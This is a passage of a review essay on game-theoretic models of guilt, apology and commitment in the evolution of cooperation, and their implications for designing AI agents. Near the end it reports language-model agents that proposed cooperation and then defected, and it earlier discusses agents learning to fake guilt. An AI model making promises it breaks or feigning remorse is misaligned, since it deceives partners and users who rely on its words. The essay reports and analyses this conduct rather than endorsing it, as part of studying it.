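The multiplier is 11 because a social agent loses s in each of ten rounds with a defector, but only once with a partner like itself. For b = 2 and c = 1, both conditions hold only if s is below about 0.72.

Even then, other strategies can displace social guilt. Non-social reformers treat other guilt-prone agents just as social reformers do but save s, so they displace them. Pure defectors then displace the non-social reformers, and social guilt can displace the defectors in turn. Unconditional cooperators also displace social reformers once k + s exceeds c, and defectors easily exploit these cooperators. In the simulations, social guilt is therefore most common when s is small and k is close to c, while non-social guilt never becomes established.

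Results change when agents play with and copy only their neighbours. On the square grid, with b = 2 and s at 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominates for k from about 1 to 8. This is nearly the whole range, 1 to 9, in which it beats both unreformed and pure defectors in pairwise comparisons at s = 0. The second leak does less damage here because unconditional cooperators can survive in clusters. Some non-social agents also survive at intermediate values of k when s is 0.1 or more.

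The paper also tests scale-free networks of 1,000 agents, with an average of four links per agent and a few hubs that have very many. The results resemble those on the grid when b = 2, but when b = 4, cooperation is higher than on the grid and non-social guilt becomes common at every cost tested.

A simple calculation shows how clusters protect non-social guilt on the grid, and why the benefit b matters. At a straight border between non-social reformers and pure defectors, with k = 1, each reformer has three neighbours of its own kind and one defector. When b = 4, it earns 3 × 26 − 10 = 68 over ten rounds with each neighbour. A defector at the border has only one reformer to exploit and earns 36, so it is likely to copy the reformer. When b = 2, the reformer earns 14 and the defector 18, and the defectors advance. A reformer inside the cluster never meets a defector, and it loses no payoff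 to watching its partners.

Guilt accounts for only part of the cooperation on networks. At b = 4, unconditional cooperators dominate the grid for many combinations of k and s. The network results still weaken the claim in both surveys that guilt must be social to succeed, because that claim holds only where everyone can meet everyone.

### Faked guilt

Social guilt depends on observing what a partner feels. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, observing lowers a player's payoff. They assume that the observation is always correct, and none of their six strategies involves faking guilt.

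Adding an agent that fakes guilt convincingly, without losing any payoff, and keeps defecting would change the well-mixed result. Against a social reformer, with b = 2, c = 1 and s = 0, the faker gets a payoff of 18 and the reformer gets −9 − k. In the risk-dominance test, the reformers' total is (9 − k) + (−9 − k) = −2k and the fakers' total is 18 + 0 = 18, so the fakers win for any k. Social guilt would then offer no more protection than non-social guilt.

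Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, included this problem in an independent model. Their payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus 1 per player per round, so the two groups' results are easy to compare. The basic strategy is the grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects. A guilt-prone version gives up some payoff to apologise after defecting by mistake, and forgives partners who apologise. Fakers always defect, and each of their apologies succeeds with probability p.

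An apology of the same size weighs more heavily on a faker, because a guilt-prone agent gets a long spell of cooperation from one apology, while a faker gets only one more chance to defect. A low p also shortens the exploitation. If matches last 20 rounds on average and nobody errs, a faker can exploit a guilt-prone partner for about ten rounds at p = 0.95, but about two at p = 0.5.

Rosenstock and O'Connor find that a guilt-prone population can often resist small numbers of other strategies, especially when matches are long. The easier guilt is to fake, the more an apology must cost. They then estimate how likely guilt is to evolve by running 10,000 simulations from different starting mixtures and counting how many end with everyone guilt-prone. With one move in a hundred going wrong, the best of the costs they tried is 0.4 at p = 0.95 and 0.2 at p = 0.9. At lower values of p, any cost makes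 guilt less likely to evolve, because it burdens honest agents more than it deters fakers. Guilt does better if the same forgiveness costs fakers more than it costs honest agents.

Both groups find that costly apologies keep out fakers, but in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model the cost can be well below the threshold set by γ > c, which would be 1. The difference arises because Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' agents either accept every apology or judge it only by its cost, so cost is their only defence against fakers. A partner who sometimes detects fakers can accept a less costly apology. Detection, even if imperfect, is therefore also the better candidate for helping social guilt survive.

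Pure defection is also stable at every setting of Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, so guilt can evolve only if the population starts with a favourable mixture of strategies. They also acknowledge that their guilt-prone strategy combines apologising and forgiving, without explaining how the two came together.

### Asking what might have been

In all these models, agents learn by copying others. In 2019, Pereira and Francisco Santos studied agents that can also learn by counterfactual thinking. After a game, these agents compare what they earned with what they would have earned from the other choice, and switch if the other choice would have been better. The game was a stag hunt for groups, in which a joint project succeeds only if enough members take part.

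An invented example shows why counterfactual thinking helps. Five agents share a project that needs three contributors. Contributing costs 1, and success gives everybody 3. If only two contribute, the project fails and they end up with −1, while the others get 0, so an imitator copies those who held back. A counterfactual thinker who held back sees that its own contribution would have completed the project and earned it 3 − 1 = 2, so next time it contributes. If three contribute, an imitator copies the free-riders, who get 3 while contributors get 2. A counterfactual thinker among the contributors sees that the project would have failed without its contribution, leaving it with 0 instead of 2.

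Pereira and colleagues report that even a small share of counterfactual thinkers raises cooperation significantly in a population that otherwise learns by imitation. They find little effect in games that don't require coordination, such as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where counterfactual reasoning always leads to defection.

Han and Pereira propose two extensions to the research on guilt. In the first, guilty agents offer a larger apology than others do, and their partners forgive them more readily. They predict that this would speed up cooperation, although the 2015 results suggest that it would backfire if the apology became too large. In the second, an agent adjusts its guilt by counterfactual thinking. It might conclude that it would have done better if it had felt guilty earlier, and raise its level of guilt.

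The ten-round example suggests what such an agent would learn. A non-social reformer that met a pure defector would find that it could have earned 0 instead of −9 − k, and would feel less guilt next time. A pure defector that met a social reformer would find that guilt would have earned it 9 − k instead of 0. To work this out, it would need to know how its partner would have responded, which is harder than looking up a payoff. But an agent able to do this could also discover that faking guilt convincingly, without changing its behaviour, would have earned it 18.

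## What do the models show about human morality and the design of machines?

Pereira and colleagues conclude from these models that moral capacities are "necessary" for identifying free-riders and false commitments, recognising intentions and detecting guilt. They expect these conclusions to hold "regardless of cultural specificities", and they suggest designing guilt into future artificial agents. Their article contains no new results, so the strength of these claims depends on the studies it is based on.

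### Necessary for what?

Part of the claim is true by definition, since an agent cannot recognise intentions without the capacity to do so. The more interesting version is that a population needs such capacities to cooperate. Pereira and colleagues say that populations without them fail to reach the same stable cooperation. But that result compares two lists of strategies, one with intention recognisers and one without. If defectors win in the second case, none of the remaining strategies can keep them out, though a strategy on neither list still might.

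Tit-for-tat is a simple rival. Suppose it faces only constant defectors, and nobody makes mistakes. Over m rounds it earns m(b − c) with its own kind and loses c once to a defector, who gains b. It is therefore risk-dominant if

m(b − c) − c > b,

or m > (b + c)/(b − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, matches must last more than three rounds, whereas the corpus-based recogniser needs more than four. Recognising intentions often does better than tit-for-tat, especially when players make mistakes, but that does not make it a necessity.

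Cooperation can also evolve in ways that need even less thought. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021), a review of the field, sorts the standard explanations into repeated play, choice of partner and population structure, which includes kinship. By Hamilton's rule, helping a relative can evolve if rb > c, where r is the degree of relatedness, provided that relatives do not compete as closely as they help each other. The group's models of commitment, apology and guilt include neither kinship nor reputation among strangers.

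Pereira and colleagues could reply that kinship and tit-for-tat sustain little cooperation among humans because human societies are large, noisy and full of strangers. That is plausible, but to support it the group would have to make its moral agents compete with agents that rely on kinship or reputation.

The claim about cultures has less support. The models' results do not depend on culture, but only because the models leave it out. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a comparison of real people in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People in Western, industrialised, rich societies made higher offers, and demanded more, than people in almost any of 15 small-scale societies. People elsewhere also had an idea of an unfair offer, but the level at which they objected varied. Differences in level matter a great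 deal in the group's models, where an apology slightly below the threshold does more harm than no apology.

### From what survives to what is right

Pereira and colleagues reject consensus as a guide to right action, yet a strategy succeeds in their models when most agents have copied it. Agents copy whoever earns more, which is not obviously a more moral way to reach a majority than an opinion poll. Some of the successful strategies are morally unattractive, such as the recognisers that exploit unconditional cooperators.

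The best defence of the models is that they show which arrangements can last, though they leave open which are right. A norm that collapses when the first free-rider appears is of little use, however admirable. Unlike a survey of what people approve of now, a model can show why a practice lasts and what would undo it, which anyone with a moral aim would want to know.

Cooperation alone cannot supply a moral aim, so the aim has to come from somewhere else. In the surveys' illustration of the prisoner's dilemma, the players who cooperate are two suspects who keep quiet. The payoff table does not include their victims, and whether anyone should welcome the suspects' success depends on what they did.

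Pereira and Lopes's book *Machine Ethics* (2020) addresses these larger questions. According to a review by the philosopher White (2020), its introduction presents morality as doing the right things, for instance producing the greatest good for the greatest number. That would give the models an aim, but it is also an established moral theory, and the group hoped to do without one.

White's review is friendly. He values the research as a way of seeing where a society's rules might lead over generations, and he thinks it could help policy makers. His main complaint is that the authors overlook religions, which he sees as technologies made to direct a population towards a common good. He also says that the book contains surprisingly little about the computer models and that the authors simply accept their results. White largely accepts the results too. He offers policy makers the example of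 a level beyond which more compensation brings no improvement, but that level is only a rule of thumb in the underlying model.

### Commitment without a contract

In the group's models, a commitment is an agreement with a penalty attached. Akdeniz and van Veelen use the word for a person's disposition to act against their own interest when the time comes. They take the idea from the economist Robert Frank, who argued in the 1980s that moral feelings make such dispositions credible. Although acting on the disposition lowers a person's fitness, having it can raise fitness because other people treat a committed person differently.

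Two small games show how a readiness to be angry, or honesty, can earn a player more money. In an ultimatum game over 4 euros, a responder who cares only about money will accept 1 euro, so a proposer who knows this offers no more. A responder known to get angry and reject anything below 2 euros gets 2. In the trust game, one player can send 3 euros to another. The money doubles on the way, and the receiver decides how much of the 6 euros to return. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so the sender keeps the 3 euros and the receiver gets nothing. If the receiver is known to be honest and return 4 euros, the sender ends up with 4 and the receiver with 2.

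Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that this fits human behaviour better than models built on the prisoner's dilemma do. People reject unfair offers even in one-off games, but less often when a computer made the offer or when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. A disposition that evolved to influence proposers would produce those differences, whereas a fixed dislike of inequality would not. The argument may also explain why humans differ from other apes, which live in similar groups and also meet repeatedly. Human livelihoods depend on joint plans, which a partner can betray halfway through.

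This supports the view of Pereira's group that commitment is near the centre of morality and that sincerity has a strategic function. It also partly answers the question of who enforces promises, because an inner commitment needs no court, though observers must be able to recognise it. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a study in which people looking at photographs guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. They also accept that fakers would spread if everyone trusted the signs of commitment, so they expect a "never-ending tug of war" instead of a stable outcome. Faked guilt raises the same problem for the models of Pereira's group.

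The paper also challenges the group's method. Copying successful neighbours makes sense for agents who don't understand the game. Agents who did understand it would compare their own options and defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, as Pereira and Santos's counterfactual thinkers do. This objection applies less to the group's models of agreements. Once an agent has accepted an agreement, cooperating earns b − c and defecting earns b − δ, so if δ is greater than c, even an agent that understands the game keeps its promise.

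A more serious challenge is that commitment need not serve the common good. Akdeniz and van Veelen give the example of a mafia boss who destroys businesses that don't pay enough protection money. Destroying a business brings in no money, but a reputation for doing it makes other owners pay. In the simplest version of their argument, where proposers can see what each responder will accept, selection favours responders who demand ever more.

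The group's basic commitment model cannot produce extortion, because the only agreement agents can offer is a promise to cooperate, and a partner, unlike a shopkeeper facing the mafia, can refuse without losing anything. The model therefore shows that a capacity for commitment spreads when the modeller lets agents use it only for cooperation.

### Experiments with people

Pereira and colleagues say that experimental psychology confirms their finding that an apology must be costly enough but not too costly. The experiments they cite are consistent with parts of the finding, but the researchers who ran them were not testing the group's models.

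Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, tested a signalling model of their own. Somebody has wronged a partner and gained b_e. If the relationship continues, each further round of cooperation is worth b_c, and the chance of another round is w, so the future is worth b_c × w/(1 − w). An exploiter who doesn't value the relationship will not pay more than b_e to save it. An apology that costs a therefore identifies someone who does value it if

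b_e < a < b_c × w/(1 − w).

With b_e = 2, b_c = 1 and w = 0.9, the apology must cost between 2 and 9. The lower limit follows the same logic as the group's condition γ > c, which is that apologising has to cost more than the wrongdoer gained.

In two of their experiments, people imagined that someone had wronged them and then apologised. The costly apology came with a gift in the first experiment and involved some inconvenience to the wrongdoer in the second, such as cancelling a part-time job to apologise sooner. In the third, participants were told that a partner, who was fictitious, had given them only 200 of 1,000 yen. They then received an apology that the partner had supposedly sent either for free or for a fee. Participants in all three experiments judged the costly apology more sincere, and those who received it in the third also did not send a complaint.

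In the second and third experiments, nobody benefited from the cost, so people were responding to the sacrifice itself. The apology payment in the group's model goes to the injured player, so these two experiments are closer to the group's guilt cost than to that payment. They also measure perceived sincerity, which Ohtsubo and Watanabe distinguish from forgiveness.

Evidence on forgiveness is mixed. In a field experiment by Johannes Abeler and colleagues, customers forgave a firm more often after a plain apology than after an offer of money. This result is hard to explain with a model in which only the size of the payment matters.

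Fischbacher and Utikal (2013) studied intention in *On the acceptance of apologies*. In their game, described in a 2010 working paper of the same title, player A answers a quiz question. A correct answer takes 40 points from A and gives player B 120. B then gets a question on the same terms, so B does best by answering wrongly after A has answered correctly. Participants could solve about 85% of the questions, so B might answer wrongly out of selfishness or ignorance. B can then send A a message, and A can pay 0.2 points for each point it takes away from B. The participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner. The working paper reports 356 participants, although its five treatment groups add up to 304.

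After an ambiguous wrong answer, people who apologised were less likely to be punished than those who said nothing, even when the apology was free. In another treatment, players chose whether to give, so a refusal was clearly deliberate, and apologising increased punishment. Players apologised mainly when they risked punishment, which suggests that many apologies were strategic.

Victims in the experiment either accepted an apology and did not punish, or rejected it and punished in full. This closely matches the group's model, in which agents forgive completely or not at all. But the simulated agents respond only to how much the apologiser pays, while the people in the experiment cared about intention and often accepted words alone. A model that combined apology with intention recognition would be closer to what they did.

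Pereira and colleagues state that prior commitments are "essential" to cooperation in large, diverse populations, and support this by citing Cherry and McEvoy's experiment on enforcing environmental agreements where institutions are weak. An experiment of this kind can show that an agreement helps, but it can hardly show that nothing else would.

They recommend training prisoners to think about how things could have gone better, as a way to speed up parole and improve behaviour after release. They report that such programmes increase self-blame and feelings of guilt, and their own result is that cooperation improves as guilt spreads. Their model also gives a reason for caution. In it, pure defectors exploit guilt-prone agents, and a reformed prisoner who returns to companions without guilt is in the same position as those agents.

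### Machines that make agreements

The group's work suggests giving AI agents the ability to make agreements, giving them a guilt penalty, and writing rules for the companies that develop them. The first idea has the most evidence, much of it from other researchers.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with instructions to maximise their own points. They then added different mechanisms to help the players cooperate. Under the contract mechanism, each player proposed payments that depended on the players' actions, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if they accepted it. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after simulated selection,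 in which language models that earn more become more common.

| Aid to cooperation | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate | 0.70 | 1.00 |
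| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, much as one would expect from the group's work. But after selection, repeated play without a contract did nearly as well. In their written reasoning, the agents mostly cited their own payoff. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic". Their results are evidence against the idea that cooperation needs guilt or apology, but less clearly against the need for intention recognition, because a language model may well be working out what its partner intends.

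Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied a harder setting in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each step, and start without the chips that some routes require. In one version, they can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but they can break those promises. The agents can also negotiate a contract before they start, which is either turned into code or left in ordinary language for another model to interpret. Wyse and colleagues found that such contracts can improve cooperation more than trading does.

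In both studies, the experimenters provided software that enforced agreements by carrying out the payments, so no agent had to find a cheat and collect payment from it. Agents that trade on a platform might have such a service. The group's models give a reason to build one, as long as arranging agreements costs little.

### Machines that apologise or feel guilt

The case for a guilt cost is less straightforward, because a designer who can make an agent lose payoff after defecting could also program it to cooperate. Unlike an agent programmed that way, one with social guilt stops cooperating with partners who show no guilt. This is an advantage if users choose agents by their results, because an agent that anyone can exploit would soon lose its users. But an agent with social guilt has to tell whether another machine's guilt is real.

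Han and his colleagues tested something close to this in *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026). They paired agents running on the same language model and gave each pair the result of a prisoner's dilemma round. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and chose a move for the next round. Across 8,640 trials, the researchers varied the result, the payoffs and what the agents knew of the past. In one experiment, an apologising agent could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers apologies with this compensation that agents made after defecting against a cooperating partner.

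| Model | Trials with compensation | Average points paid | Apologiser cooperates next | Partner cooperates next | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved like the successful agents in the group's simulations, which compensate for a wrong and return to cooperation. Mistral offered compensation every time but almost never got cooperation in return. Claude's apologies led to mutual cooperation more often without compensation (nine of 16 trials) than with it (three of 14). The size of the compensation does not explain the differences. In two of the three payoff settings, defecting against a cooperator gains the wrongdoer only 2 points, less than any of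 the four models' average compensation. In the third setting, it gains 5.

The agents' words were an even poorer guide to their behaviour. When apologising did not reduce an agent's payoff and the agents had no information about earlier rounds, Mistral apologised every time its partner had exploited it, and both agents then defected in all 30 trials. Some agents proposed cooperation and then defected. Claude once described the defecting option as cooperation, so confusion may explain some of these cases better than deceit.

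Claude also behaved in a way that resembles social guilt. After defecting against a cooperator, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but in only 23% if it alone had apologised.

These trials do not show whether apologising would survive selection. The experiment ended after the agents made one more move, so they never gained or lost anything from a restored relationship, and the compensation did not affect any later payoff. Because the agents chose when to pay, the results cannot show that paying caused the later cooperation. The trials do show that a partner's readiness to forgive, which the group's model assumes, varies greatly between real systems.

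### Rules for AI developers

The third idea concerns companies and governments, and the agents in these models are developers, not machines. Penalizing unsafe developers in an AI race is over-regulation when it suppresses risks worth taking. Pereira and colleagues report that in several scenarios rewarding safe developers works better, because it speeds up their work without holding back useful innovation. To choose between these policies, a regulator needs to know how long the race will last, how great the risks are and what there is to gain, but this information is usually missing early on. The group therefore proposes voluntary safety agreements, with penalties only for developers who sign and then break them. This leaves the decision to the developers, who may know more than the regulator. It works less well if much of the harm would fall on people outside the race, since a developer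 could then refuse to sign even when the risk is not worth taking.
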